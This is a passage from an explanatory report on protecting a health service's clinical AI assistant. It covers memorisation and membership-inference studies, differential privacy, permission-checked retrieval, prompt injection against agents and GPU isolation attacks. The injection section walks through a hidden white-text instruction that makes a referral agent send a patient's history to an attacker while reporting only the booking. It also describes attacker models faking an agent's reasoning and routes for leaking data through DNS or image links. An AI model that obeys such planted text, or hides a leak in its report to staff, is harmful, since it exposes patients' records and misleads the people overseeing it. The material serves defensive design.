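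The second experiment, from *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models* (Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski, 2026), tested membership, meaning whether a given passage was in the training data. The researchers trained Llama-2, a model with 7 billion weights, further on 10,000 short news passages, then tried to tell these from 10,000 others. They compared the trained model with the original, looking only at places where the trained model's first guess was wrong. If a passage had been in the training data, the trained model usually still gave the correct word fragment a higher probability than the original did. Their score divides the total rise in these probabilities by the total fall.

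The test detected 99.0% of the training passages with the threshold set to wrongly flag 1% of the other passages. It detected only 17.6% when the team had trained the model with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and adds a small set of new ones.

Even with the stronger result, half of the letters flagged will be false alarms if one in 100 of the letters that a thief tests was in the training data. The thief also needs the letter itself, the original model and the probability of each word fragment. The health service can withhold the probabilities by having its gateway return only text, but someone who has stolen the weights can calculate them.

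### What this means for the health service's model

The health service's model has about 60 times as many weights as the one in the Yale experiment, and learns from 200 times as many documents. These differences probably have opposite effects on memorisation. *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025) cites earlier work in which memorisation increased with model size, repetition and prompt length. More training data tends to weaken the traces of each document. Ilić and colleagues measured the chance that their test would rank a random training passage above a random outside one, where guessing would score 0.5. When they increased a smaller model's training set from 10,000 passages to 250,000, the score fell from 0.87 to 0.72.

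Some studies of medical models have found much less leakage. Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models*, trained a model on the histories of 228,508 patients. They attached a random label, A or B, to each history so medical knowledge could not help the model guess it. Their test for recovering the labels scored 0.549 for training patients and about 0.5 for others. When they deliberately overtrained a model on 1,000 patients, the score rose to 1.000, which shows the test could detect strong memorisation. But the model had only 50 million weights and learned from medical codes, which are more uniform than letters.

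*Exploring Membership Inference Vulnerabilities in Clinical Large Language Models* (Nemecek, Yun and colleagues, 2025) reports a score of only 0.54 against Llemr, a medical question-answering model. This is weaker reassurance because the paper's main test relied on the model's overall confidence. In one comparison by Ilić and colleagues, a test of that kind found 5.5% of training passages, while their own test found 82.6%.

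None of these results gives a reliable leak rate for the health service, so the service has to run both kinds of test on its own model. But the Yale experiment allows a rough estimate. Masking will leave a name in about 10,000 of the 2 million letters. If the model leaked names at the Yale rate of 901 per 10,000 records, it could leak about 900 of these names.

### Leaving letters out and cleaning the rest

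The surest way to prevent a model from reproducing a letter from its training data is to leave the letter out, but this lowers accuracy somewhat. In the Yale experiment, training on the records raised the share of correct first diagnoses from 48.6% to 54.8%, and by 12.6 percentage points in kidney medicine. The health service excludes psychiatric and sexual health letters from training. It includes other letters only if training on them improves accuracy by at least three points over the original model with retrieval.

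The next step is to remove both exact and altered duplicates, since repetition strengthens memorisation. In *The mosaic memory of large language models*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026) planted passages in training data along with altered copies. A copy with 10% of its word fragments replaced added at least 0.6 times as much to memorisation as an exact copy, and one with half replaced added 0.13 to 0.19 times as much.

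Hospital letters often repeat a patient's history with small changes. If 20 letters contain the same paragraph with about 10% of the words changed each time, a program that looks for exact copies will remove none of them, even though a model trained on them would memorize the paragraph about as well as if it had seen roughly 12 exact copies. The health service therefore compares each patient's letters and keeps only the newest version of any paragraph that is mostly the same.

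Removing identifiers helps, but it leaves other sensitive details. Li and colleagues read 200 outputs that overlapped with the original records and found 30 identifiers that an automatic tool had missed, though 23 of these were only the patient's sex. They also found 98 details, such as a history of alcohol use, that fall outside the standard definition of an identifier.

Stopping training early helps only partly. In the same study, memorisation had already risen substantially by the third or fourth pass through the records, while accuracy kept improving until the seventh. The health service stops when accuracy peaks and uses LoRA, which makes memorisation less likely but does not rule it out.

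### Differential privacy

Differential privacy does provide a guarantee. It limits how much any one record can change the result of training. Pure differential privacy requires that, for every possible set of results S:

P(S, with the record) ≤ e^ε × P(S, without the record)

The same must hold with the two sides swapped. Here e is about 2.718, and the developer chooses ε (epsilon). Seeing the finished model can therefore raise someone's estimate of the odds that it was trained on a given record by at most a factor of e^ε, so a smaller ε gives more privacy.

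| ε | Odds rise by at most | Highest certainty, starting from even odds | Starting from 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 times | 73% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 7.4 times | 88% | 6.9% |
| 6 | 403 times | 99.8% | 80% |
| 8 | 2,981 times | 99.97% | 97% |

At ε = 1, for example, even odds become at most 2.718 to 1, a probability of about 73%. At ε = 8, the guarantee permits near certainty, so a supplier who promises "differential privacy" without stating ε has promised very little.

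To train a model this way, a program calculates a correction from each example, caps the size of each correction, and adds random noise to their total. The noise hides any single example's contribution, but it also hides some of what the model should learn.

The guarantee for this kind of training usually has a second number, δ (delta), which allows a small exception to the bound. Even a δ of 1 in 100,000 can be too large, because a program that published each letter in full with that probability would satisfy the guarantee and publish about 20 of the 2 million letters. The buyer also needs to know what counts as one record. If ε is 1 per letter, a patient with 20 letters has the weaker guarantee of ε = 20. NIST's *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) is a useful reference for the contract.

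### What differential privacy costs

In *VaultGemma*, Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) describe a Google model with 1 billion weights, trained from the start with differential privacy, with ε of at most 2 for each passage of 1,024 word fragments. They tested it on about a million training passages and detected no memorisation. The model answered 11% of questions correctly in a trivia test, against 40% for a Google model of the same size trained without differential privacy. They compare its usefulness with that of non-private models from about five years earlier. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) also reports lower factual accuracy, with an average score on science topics of 39.5% with differential privacy and 50.4% without it.

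The loss can be just as large on hospital text. Dufour and Duncan (2025), in *How to Train Private Clinical Language Models*, trained models to assign diagnosis codes to discharge summaries and scored them from 0 to 1, penalising both wrong and missed codes. Without differential privacy, the model scored 0.52. The best private version scored 0.26 at ε = 2 and 0.33 at ε = 6.

*PrivMedChat* (2026) reports that private training only modestly reduced the performance of a medical chatbot, whose accuracy on questions about medical research stayed between 53% and 55%. But the private versions leaned towards answering "yes", and a program that always answered "yes" would score about 55% on that test. In *What Hard Tokens Reveal* (2026), private training lowered the accuracy of GPT-2, a small older model, by 7% to 33% on four sets of medical questions.

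One argument for accepting a large ε is that attacks in practice fall far short of what the guarantee permits. Dufour and Duncan found that at ε = 2, 4 or 6, membership tests did no better than guessing. But their tests scored only 0.57 against the unprotected model, so they might have missed a weak leak in the private models. A stronger attack may also appear after a model is released, when nobody can withdraw the copies.

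The health service does not use differential privacy for the assistant, because losing this much accuracy could harm patients and the model stays inside a protected network. When it gives universities or companies any model trained on patient records, it does require differential privacy, with ε of at most 2 per patient.

### Keeping records outside the model

Retrieval avoids much of this trade-off because facts about a patient stay in records that staff can correct, delete or restrict without retraining the model.

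A shared index can undo those restrictions because the software that builds it often uses an account that can read everything. Unless that software also copies each letter's access rules, the search returns the passages that best match the question, regardless of who is asking. A receptionist who asks about sick leave could receive a colleague's psychiatric letter.

The vectors, the lists of numbers that represent each piece's meaning, also need protection. In 2023, John Morris and colleagues at Cornell University showed that a program could reconstruct 92% of 32-fragment passages exactly from their vectors. They also recovered full names from the vectors of clinical notes. A stolen set of vectors is therefore nearly as bad as a stolen set of letters, though a supplier may describe vectors as anonymous because they look meaningless. The health service creates its own vectors, but Guo and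 Tomlinson note that some organisations use a larger outside data centre to create theirs, which means sending it the text.

### Two clinicians ask the same question

Suppose a psychiatrist and a physiotherapist are treating the same man. The index holds his records in 60 pieces, 12 of them from psychiatric letters that the physiotherapist isn't allowed to read. Each clinician asks the AI assistant what to know before tomorrow's appointment, and the software retrieves the five most relevant pieces.

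| Step | Psychiatrist | Physiotherapist |
|---|---|---|
| The software checks current rights | May read everything | May read everything except psychiatric letters |
| It limits the search | 60 pieces | 48 pieces |
| It retrieves the five closest | Three psychiatric letters, a recent fall, the medicine list | A recent fall, the medicine list, a hip X-ray, a walking test, a note on dizziness |
| The model writes an answer | Covers his mood, treatment and fall | Covers his fall, hip and balance |

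The software has to check permissions before it searches. If it searched all 60 pieces and then removed the forbidden ones, the physiotherapist would be left with two and would not learn about the hip. Giving the model everything and instructing it to keep the psychiatric letters secret would be worse, because models do not follow such instructions reliably, and hostile text in a document may override them.

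The software must look up clinicians' access rights each time they ask a question. If it relies on a copy made last night, someone who left the ward this morning can still search the ward's records. Many systems also save answers to common questions to reduce computing time, and these need the same check. Without it, the software could give the physiotherapist an answer generated for the psychiatrist.

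Permission checks cannot prevent every inference. A physiotherapist who sees lithium on a patient's medicine list can guess that the patient has bipolar disorder. Hiding the drug would protect the patient's privacy, but lithium can cause tremor and unsteadiness, which matter to someone helping the patient walk. A senior clinician has to decide such cases, and the software should apply that decision consistently.

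### Copying a model through its answers

Someone can copy much of a model's ability by asking it a large number of questions and training another model on the answers, without stealing its weights. In 2023, a Stanford University team collected 52,000 examples from an OpenAI model for less than $500 and used them to train a small open model that behaved similarly on many tasks.

That many questions would be about 5% of the health service's daily traffic. At the gateway's limit of 20 questions a minute, one account could finish the copying in just 43 hours. A limit of 300 a day, six times what the average clinician asks, would stretch this to 173 days. A hundred stolen accounts could still finish in less than two days under that limit, so the gateway also looks for groups of accounts that ask unusually varied questions about no particular patient.

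The health service has less to lose from someone copying its model than a company that sells its own, because the service started from an open model that anyone can download. The patient details in the answers are worth more to a thief than the assistant's writing style.

### Prompts, logs and unapproved chatbots

Clinicians type things into prompts that appear in no official record, such as a suspicion that a parent is harming a child. The health service deletes prompts from its logs after 30 days, but copies can end up elsewhere. A crash report sent to a software supplier may include the prompt that caused the crash, so the health service strips prompts from these reports before they are sent. Engineers may also save real prompts to train the next model. To keep uncleaned patient data out of the model's weights, the health service puts these prompts through the same cleaning and approval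 as letters.

The health service has much less control over chatbots that staff use on their own. Charlotte Blease and colleagues surveyed about 1,000 British family doctors in early 2024, and a fifth said they had used tools such as ChatGPT in their clinical work. If a fifth of the health service's 20,000 clinicians pasted in one letter a month, 48,000 letters a year would go to companies it may have no contract with, and some of those companies might use the letters for training.

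Blocking chatbot websites on hospital computers helps, but staff can still use their phones. A better remedy is to find out what staff use the chatbots for. If most want help drafting letters or translating leaflets, the approved assistant should do both. The health service counts blocked visits by department, without naming individuals, and treats a sudden rise as a sign that its own tool lacks something. Staff who report pasting in patient data face no punishment for a first mistake, because the security team must know about a leak before it can ask the chatbot company to delete the data.

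### What output filters catch and miss

An output filter checks each answer before the clinician sees it. It is good at finding fixed patterns, such as another patient's number. It can also block any answer that shares 30 consecutive word fragments with a training letter, the measure used in the Yale experiment.

An output filter is much worse at finding reworded private information than at finding names and numbers. For example, "The mayor's wife, who is on the cancer ward" identifies a patient without using either. A translation, or a patient number spelled out in words, may also get through. A filter that reads only the text also can't detect when a record goes to a clinician who isn't entitled to see it, because the answer would look the same if the clinician were.

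A stricter filter also blocks more legitimate answers. One that blocks every surname will block mentions of Parkinson's disease and Crohn's disease. If the filter wrongly blocks one answer in 1,000, clinicians will lose 1,000 answers a day, and some clinicians will go back to using their phones.

Commercial safeguards can also fail, even without a sophisticated attack. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four commercial models in August and September 2025. Two reproduced 77% and 70% of the first Harry Potter book nearly word for word when simply asked to continue it. The other two refused until the researchers got around their safeguards, and one then produced almost the entire book. Most of the team's attempts on other books recovered 10% or less. A famous novel appears in training data far more often than any patient's letter,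 so these percentages do not apply to hospital records.

The health service therefore uses the filter as a last check and tests the earlier ones separately:

| Requirement | Test |
|---|---|
| The model recites training letters no more often than similar letters it has never seen | Testers try 10,000 of each before every release |
| The gateway returns text without probabilities | A tester requests the probabilities |
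| A search covers only what the clinician may read at that moment | A tester loses access to a record and repeats the question a minute later |
| Saved answers never reach someone with narrower rights | Two test accounts ask the same question, the one with wider rights first |
| No account can ask more than 300 questions a day | A tester sends 301 |
| No prompt enters a training set without cleaning and approval | The auditor types an invented name into a prompt and searches the next training set for it |

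## Keeping hostile text from taking over AI assistants

Permission checks stop the assistant from showing a record to the wrong clinician, but they rely on the assistant carrying out the clinician's request. In a prompt injection attack, an outsider's text can redirect the assistant, which already has permission to read patient records.

### Why a model confuses data with instructions

*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI paper, calls an injection direct when the user types it. For example, a clinician might tell the assistant to ignore its operator's rules and show another ward's records. An indirect injection arrives in something the model reads while it works, such as a letter, a web page or the result of a database query. Indirect injections are more dangerous for the health service because the attacker needs no access to the assistant and the employee who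 sets off the attack has done nothing wrong.

A model receives the operator's rules, the clinician's question and the retrieved letter as a single run of text. Markers show where each one begins, but the model processes the markers as part of the same text. Developers train models to follow an instruction hierarchy, in which the operator's rules outrank the user's requests and both outrank anything in a document. The model learns this ranking only from examples, and no separate program enforces it.

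Training a model to ignore every instruction in a document would not work either. Willison (2025) points out in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that language models are useful because they follow instructions in text. A genuine referral letter may ask the hospital to repeat a blood test in six weeks, and an attacker can make a malicious instruction look just as ordinary.

Some attacks imitate the model's reasoning. OpenAI trained an attacker model called GPT-Red. It planted a search result that looked like the target model's earlier reasoning and cited a nonexistent policy. The target treated the passage as its own conclusion and ran a command that sent out simulated user data.

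### How one letter could extract a record

Suppose the health service uses an agent to handle 2,000 referral letters a day from outside clinics. For each letter, the agent opens the patient's record, books an appointment and writes back to the clinic. An attacker who has stolen a small clinic's password could proceed like this:

1. He writes an ordinary referral and adds a paragraph in white text on a white background. It looks like an office rule, under which every reply must include the patient's full history and go to a second address as well.
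2. The agent reads the whole letter, including the paragraph that a clerk would not see.
3. The model's next output is a command to fetch the full history, which the agent has permission to read.
4. The agent sends the history to both addresses.
5. It reports to the clerk that it has booked the appointment, which is true.

Because the agent has its own narrow access rights, each referral letter can expose only one patient's record. But the attacker chooses which patient to name, so he can get a minister's file by sending a referral letter for the minister.

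For *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran a public competition in which most attacks counted only if the agent's final answer gave no sign of them. In one scenario, a fake marketing email made an assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The agent's log would show this, but Dziemian and colleagues consider such logs too long and complex for people to check effectively.

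### The dangerous combination

An agent can leak data this way if it has access to private data, reads untrusted text and has a way to send data out. Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". The referral agent has all three, and removing any one would stop the theft:

- Private data: an agent that cannot open patient records can leak only the letter, which the attacker wrote.
- Untrusted text: if the agent reads only what the health service's own staff have written, an outsider has nowhere to put his instructions.
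- A way out: if the agent books appointments but a clerk writes every reply, the history stays inside.

Untrusted text is the hardest of these to remove in a hospital. Outside letters and patients' own messages are still untrusted after somebody files them in the patient's record. Notes that an agent saves for later can also carry hostile text into its next task. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) lists poisoned memory among four attacks on AI agents that separate research teams demonstrated within ten days in July. The referral agent therefore starts work on each letter with no notes from the previous one.

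It is usually easier to block the routes by which data can leave, but some are easy to overlook. *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* (Poireault, 2026) describes SalesBleed, a set of flaws in the AI agents that Salesforce sells to businesses. Attackers could use prompt injection to extract customer data without anyone clicking anything. The data left through DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses. PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* reports a similar flaw in Rovo, an assistant that can read a company's documents and support tickets. An organisation-wide control on web searches did not prevent the leak.

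The health service blocks DNS lookups from its computing zone and displays the assistant's answers as plain text, without links or images. If answers could include images from the web, an attacker could hide part of a record in an image's address, and the clinician's computer would automatically send out that address when it loaded the image.

Breaking the combination does not stop an attacker who wants to do damage rather than steal data. A hostile letter could still make the agent cancel an appointment or leave an allergy out of a summary. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) tested models on instructions hidden in the documents they use to produce compliance paperwork. Claude Sonnet 5 followed 2% of the instructions aimed at stealing data, but 10.7% on average across all kinds of attack. GPT-4o, an older model, followed 40% of the data-theft instructions and every one that told it to falsify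 its output. A hospital that tests its assistant only for leaks would miss this kind of damage.

### Attack success rates since 2025

In January 2025 the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed CAISI, published early experiments on agent hijacking, its term for indirect injection against agents. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes tests in simulated settings, including an office and a bank, on an agent that used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the most resistant models. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. Testers then developed new attacks on some of the office tasks and tried them on others. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time.

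The institute also repeated five malicious tasks 25 times each, which raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%. One task was to email a user's five largest files to a stranger, delete the originals and demand a ransom. Based on these results, CAISI warns against judging risk by an average alone, since a rare success at stealing data can do more harm than many successes at sending harmless emails.

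Models have since become much better at resisting familiar attacks. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran in late 2025, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and every model failed at least once. The participants could see the agent's conversation and knew which action to aim for, so most real attackers would probably do worse. When Wallace and colleagues replayed human attacks from the competition against OpenAI's newer GPT-5.6, none worked. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 5 resisted injection in all 129 of Anthropic's browser scenarios, and that in a more general test, attackers succeeded in 2.0% of cases after 15 tries.

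In November, *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) found that the problem is further from solved than these results could suggest. The Google DeepMind team built 100 scenarios in which an agent carries out a user's task, such as booking a tutor. The attacker could alter the last tool result the agent received, and had to make the agent do something unrelated, such as recording a particular blood pressure. The team chose mostly harmless actions so that a model could not pass merely by recognising danger.

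The attacker was a group of 16 AI agents in eight teams, which shared notes and built on one another's best attempts. Each agent had 20 tries, for a total of 320. When they all ran on Gemini 4 Argon, Google's most robust model in the test, they hijacked another copy of Argon in 13% of scenarios within 150 tries and in 34% within 320. Attackers running on weaker models had hardly ever succeeded against it. The researchers had switched off the protections that Google adds around the model, so a finished product may be harder to hijack.

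The results for open models matter more to the health service, since it runs one. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, tested several with a single fixed attack message. Kurakin and colleagues tested three of the same models with attacks that adapted to the target:

| Model | Fixed message: share of attempts that succeeded | Adaptive attack: share of scenarios hijacked within 150 tries |
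|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 0.0% | 95% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.1% | 99% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.0% | 99% |

The columns are not directly comparable, because one counts single attempts and the other counts scenarios in which any attempt succeeded. Reflection's attacks also had more obviously harmful goals, such as forwarding a security code. Even so, a supplier who quotes only the fixed-message result tells the buyer very little about how well the system resists a persistent attacker. Underhill (2026) reports in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that criminals are already developing tools for indirect injection.

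### Why a low success rate is not enough

If each hostile letter has a 1% chance of working, the chance that 200 independent letters all fail is 0.99^200, or about 13%. The attacker therefore has an 87% chance of at least one success. Sending the letters through one clinic at four a day would take 50 days. Even if each letter had only a 0.1% chance of working, the attacker would have an 18% chance of at least one success.

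Repeated attacks are not independent of one another, which can help either the defender or the attacker. VentureBeat reports that a single attack on Claude Opus 4.6 operating a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time. If every try had that chance independently, the chance of at least one success would exceed 99% after 24 tries. The measured figure was 78.6% after 200 tries, or 57.1% with extra safeguards, perhaps because the model resists some attacks almost every time. But attackers can also learn from their failures. In the DeepMind experiment, the success rate rose from 13% after 150 tries to 34% after 320. With a constant chance per try, it would have reached about 26%.

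The attacker may need to send only one letter instead of 200, because he can download the open model on which the health service built its assistant and test letters on his own computer until one works. The health service's extra training makes its model slightly different, but attacks that work on one model often work on another. In the competition, attacks that succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 worked against each of the other models 44% to 81% of the time.

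OpenAI's GPT-Red practised in a simulation before attacking an AI agent that ran a vending machine in the company's office. It then posed as a trusted administrator and got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents. A limit on how many letters a clinic may send would not stop an attacker who practises in a simulation first.

### What each defence guarantees

Training is worthwhile because it defeats many attacks. Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-5.6 against GPT-Red's attacks, and fewer than 4% of GPT-Red's attempts succeeded in a separate exercise based on the competition. The model resisted between about half and 89% of the attacks in harder sets that they had kept out of training. They write that "robustness remains far from solved".

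A written warning also helps, with very little effect on ordinary tasks. Reflection added a short policy to its agent's instructions, telling it to treat retrieved text as data and never as new instructions. On one test, the success rate of the fixed attack against Reflection's own model, Beam, fell from 3.1% to 0.3%, while the agent's completion rate on ordinary tasks fell by 1 percentage point. In a separate test by the security company Gray Swan, an automated attacker with up to 200 tries still succeeded in most scenarios.

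Filters screen for hostile text before the model reads it. Like training, they work best against attacks that resemble earlier ones. Kurakin and colleagues cite 2025 research in which adaptive attacks raised the success rate against twelve defences from nearly zero to over 90%.

A stronger approach is to assume that the model will follow the hostile text, and to limit what can happen next. Kurakin and colleagues point to two such designs, CaMeL and FIDES. The health service rebuilds its referral agent on the same principle:

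1. A planning model receives the health service's instructions but never sees a letter. It writes a fixed list of steps.
2. A second model reads the letter but has no tools. It can return only a patient number, one of 40 departments and one of three levels of urgency.
3. An ordinary program carries out the steps and keeps track of where each value came from. It replies on a fixed form, which has room only for the time and place of the appointment, and sends it only to the clinic's address in the health service's own register.

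An attacker who completely controls the second model can only choose among 120 combinations of department and urgency for each patient, and none of them sends a medical history anywhere. This holds regardless of his skill or number of attempts, provided that the program has no errors and its rules cover every way data can leave the system. The design prevents only what its rules forbid, so he can still waste an urgent appointment or learn when a patient has one.

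| Defence | What it does | What it guarantees | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Makes the model resist more attacks | Nothing against a new attack | Large, but mostly for the developer |
| Warning in the instructions | Lowers the success rate further | Nothing | About one ordinary task in 100, in Reflection's test |
| Filter on incoming text | Blocks familiar attacks | Nothing against new wording | Some genuine letters wait for a clerk |
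| Separate planning | Keeps letters away from the model that chooses the steps | No letter can add a step | Staff handle unusual requests |
| Permission checks in ordinary code | Refuse forbidden actions | No reply goes to an unregistered address | Staff keep the register up to date |

Some letters do not fit the new design. For example, a family doctor may ask the hospital to phone the patient's daughter first, or to reply to a temporary address. If 5% of letters are like this, staff have to handle 100 a day by hand, which takes five hours at three minutes each. The same design would be much less practical for the assistant that answers clinicians' questions, because a useful summary needs free text. For that assistant, the health service blocks the routes by which data could leave and tells clinicians to check the original record before they act on a summary.

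Wallace and colleagues hope that training attackers and defenders against each other will let models keep pace with new attacks. This may work for the leading companies, but a public service often runs the same model for years, while an attacker can switch to a better one the day it comes out. The health service should therefore use the most attack-resistant model it can get, but design the agent as if an attacker will eventually take over the model.

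### Which actions need human approval

Some useful actions are too dangerous to automate and too varied for a fixed rule. Reflection is letting Beam run a vending business in its New York office, but controls outside the model cap its spending and require a person to approve bank transfers. The health service similarly requires approval when an action would be hard to undo or would send patient data out:

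| Action by an agent | Rule |
|---|---|
| Read the record its task concerns, or draft text for a clinician | No approval |
| Book an appointment, or send the fixed reply form | No approval; the program allows one of each per letter |
| Cancel an appointment | A clerk approves |
| Send free text or any part of a record outside | An employee who knows the case approves |
| Prescribe a drug, or change a dose, allergy or diagnosis | The clinician responsible for the patient approves |
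| Delete records, change access rights or export records in bulk | The agent has no permission, even with approval |

Approval becomes less effective the more often people have to give it. If each of the 20,000 clinicians had to approve ten actions a day, and one of those 200,000 daily requests was hostile, the average clinician would see a hostile request once in 55 years. Almost everyone would learn to click "approve" without reading. It is hard to say how quickly this approval fatigue sets in, so the health service keeps the number of requests low and measures whether reviewers still notice bad ones.

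If a hijacked agent writes the approval request, it can make a theft look like routine correspondence. An ordinary program should therefore show the reviewer the recipient, the number of patients, the exact text to be sent and where the address came from. It should also warn the reviewer if the address appears only in the incoming letter.

Twice a week, the security team adds a fake hostile request to the real ones, which is blocked from taking effect. If reviewers approve more than one in ten of these fake requests over three months, the agent loses permission to request that kind of action until the health service has reduced the number of approvals or made the requests clearer.

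## Isolating users who share the same chips

The rules that confine an AI agent are software, so anyone who takes over the machine running them can switch them off. In the health service's centre, the attacker could be a university researcher, or someone using a researcher's stolen account, whose job runs on the same server as the assistant.

### Three parties who distrust one another

The health service owns both the records and the weights that its assistant uses, which keeps matters fairly simple. Suppose it also wants a company's model for reading X-rays, and the company refuses to hand over a readable copy of the weights. Each party now has something to guard:

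- The health service does not want the company or the centre's operator to see its X-rays.
- The company does not want the health service or the operator to copy its weights.
- The operator has to run the company's program and the health service's files, and either could contain code that attacks the machines.

The usual arrangements protect only one side. If the company runs the model on its own servers, it receives the X-rays. If it delivers the weights, the health service can copy them. Keeping everything encrypted during computation is not yet practical for AI at this scale, as Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) explains.

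### How one job reaches another's data

The simplest leak comes from memory that isn't cleared between jobs. In 2024, Tyler Sorensen and Heidy Khlaaf showed that on some AMD, Apple and Qualcomm chips, a program could read enough leftover data to reconstruct another user's conversation with a language model. Clearing the memory takes only about a twentieth of a second on a chip that has 192 gigabytes and writes 4 terabytes a second.

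A more ambitious intruder tries to take over the whole server. Most AI jobs run in containers, packages that hold a program and everything it needs. The containers on a server share one operating system, which restricts what each can access. A container usually needs NVIDIA's Container Toolkit software to use a GPU. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* describes a flaw in this toolkit, disclosed in 2025, with a severity score of 9.0 out of 10. Part of the toolkit runs with full rights on the server while a container starts, and it accepted a setting from the container that an attacker could use to make it load his own code. He could take control of the server with three lines in the file that defines a container.

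The attacker has to be able to run a container, which a research centre lets its users do. SecurityWeek reported that the attacker could then steal or alter the data and models of everyone else on the same hardware, and quoted the researchers' conclusion that "containers are not a strong security barrier". Updating the toolkit fixed that flaw, but a similar one followed. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-24260* (2026), published on 1 July, gives it a severity of 8.5. The toolkit checked something and used it a moment later, so an attacker could swap it between the check and the use. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-24260* lists versions up to 1.19.0 as affected and 1.19.1 as fixed.

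A virtual machine is a stronger barrier because it has its own operating system. An intruder who takes over that system still has to break the hypervisor, the program that divides the hardware between virtual machines. Guo and Tomlinson warn that attackers may escape from virtual machines too, so using them makes an attack slower and harder but isn't certain to prevent it.

### Flipping bits in a neighbour's memory

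Some attacks work even when the software has no flaws. Memory chips store bits as tiny electrical charges arranged in rows. Opening one row repeatedly and rapidly makes the charge in neighbouring rows leak, until a 1 becomes a 0 or the reverse. Researchers have known about this effect, called Rowhammer, in ordinary computer memory for over a decade.

*GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated a Rowhammer attack on an NVIDIA A6000, a workstation card that some cloud companies rent out. Every job on a GPU has a table that translates its memory addresses into real locations on the card. The team placed part of the attacker's table beside memory rows that the attacker could hammer. A flipped bit then made one entry point to where the team had put another part of the same table. This let the attacker rewrite the table to point to anyone's memory.

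To place the tables, the team needed to know when the card's driver created a new one, which the driver does not report to users. They kept the memory almost full and timed their own requests. A slow request meant that the driver had moved something out to make room for a table. This is a side channel, a way to learn a secret from an effect such as timing without reading the secret itself.

The attack read another program's encryption keys and a language model's weights on a card that several programs used in turn. It also changed a single instruction in a shared mathematics library, which cut the accuracy of image models and others from as much as 80% to zero. The team had switched off error correction, which is also off by default on such cards at two cloud companies they checked. The team did not examine chips divided into separate partitions by the hardware.

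Error correction stores extra bits alongside the data so that the card can repair one flipped bit in each small block and detect two. NVIDIA recommended it as the main defence, and it stopped the earlier attacks. Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, then found how to cause many more flips. The memory has a built-in defence that looks for rows opened suspiciously often, but they found that it acts only about once in every 72 refresh intervals. Their program opens decoy rows to divert this defence, and opens the rows that cause the flips up to 6.6 times as intensely as the original GPU attack did. On the A6000, the program caused about 114,000 flips per gigabyte, compared with 758 in the best previous attack.

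With so many bit flips, some fall in the same block, and the A6000 had about one uncorrectable error an hour even with error correction on. Each uncorrectable error stops every job on the card, and if recovery takes 18 minutes, the card is out of service for about five and a half hours a day. Three flips in one block can be worse, because the card may correct them wrongly and keep running. After four days of preparation, an ordinary program could take control of the whole machine in about two minutes.

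Lin and colleagues demonstrated this result only on the A6000, with a single user on the machine, although The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reported it for four types of card. They could not test it on the other three because the cloud company that rented them those cards did not let them switch error correction on. They caused no flips on any of the newer cards they tried, or on the one card they tested with the high-bandwidth memory common in data centres. This is encouraging for the health service, whose chips use that kind of memory, but a better attack may still appear, since their method caused 150 times as many flips on the A6000 as anyone had managed a few months earlier.

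OSG (2026), a consortium that pools research centres' computing, passed NVIDIA's updated advice on to them. NVIDIA recommends keeping error correction on, using data centre products where security matters most, and checking that the server restricts which parts of its main memory a GPU can reach. NVIDIA says this restriction can block or greatly limit the takeover. The restriction stops the version that relies on double flips, but the team got past it with the one triple flip they found.

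Centres should also watch for memory errors, though Lin and colleagues warn that a GPU's count of corrected errors becomes unreliable after a few thousand. The health service takes a GPU out of use after two uncorrectable errors in a day and finds out whose jobs were running on it.

### Levels of separation

The costs below are for a job that needs a tenth of a chip, at $2 per GPU-hour and eight chips per server. The costs for partitions are based on a chip that can be divided into seven, as many of NVIDIA's data centre chips can.

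| Level | What users still share | Cost per hour | Suitable for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip used in turns | The chip's memory, its driver and the server | $0.20 | Members of one project |
| Partitioned chip | The driver and the server; each user has a fixed part of the memory | $0.29 | Projects with equally modest secrets |
| Whole chip | The server and its hypervisor | $2 | Projects that need more speed, or distrust partitions |
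| Whole server | The network, storage and management systems | $16 | Confidential work, if staff check the server afterwards |
| Separate cluster of four servers | The building, power and staff | $64, plus switches and storage | Patient data |

Lin and colleagues report in *GPUBreach* that error correction on cards like the A6000 reduces speed by up to 10% and available memory by up to 6%. A university cluster of 64 such cards could lose the work of about six, which is a reasonable tradeoff for making the simpler attacks fail.

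Giving each job its own server wastes much of the hardware when jobs are small, but very little for the assistant. Its weights fill 1 terabyte, so they need at least six of the server's eight chips, which have 192 gigabytes of memory each. The text of the requests takes up much of the other two, so one copy of the model leaves little of the server for anyone else.

### Tampering below the operating system

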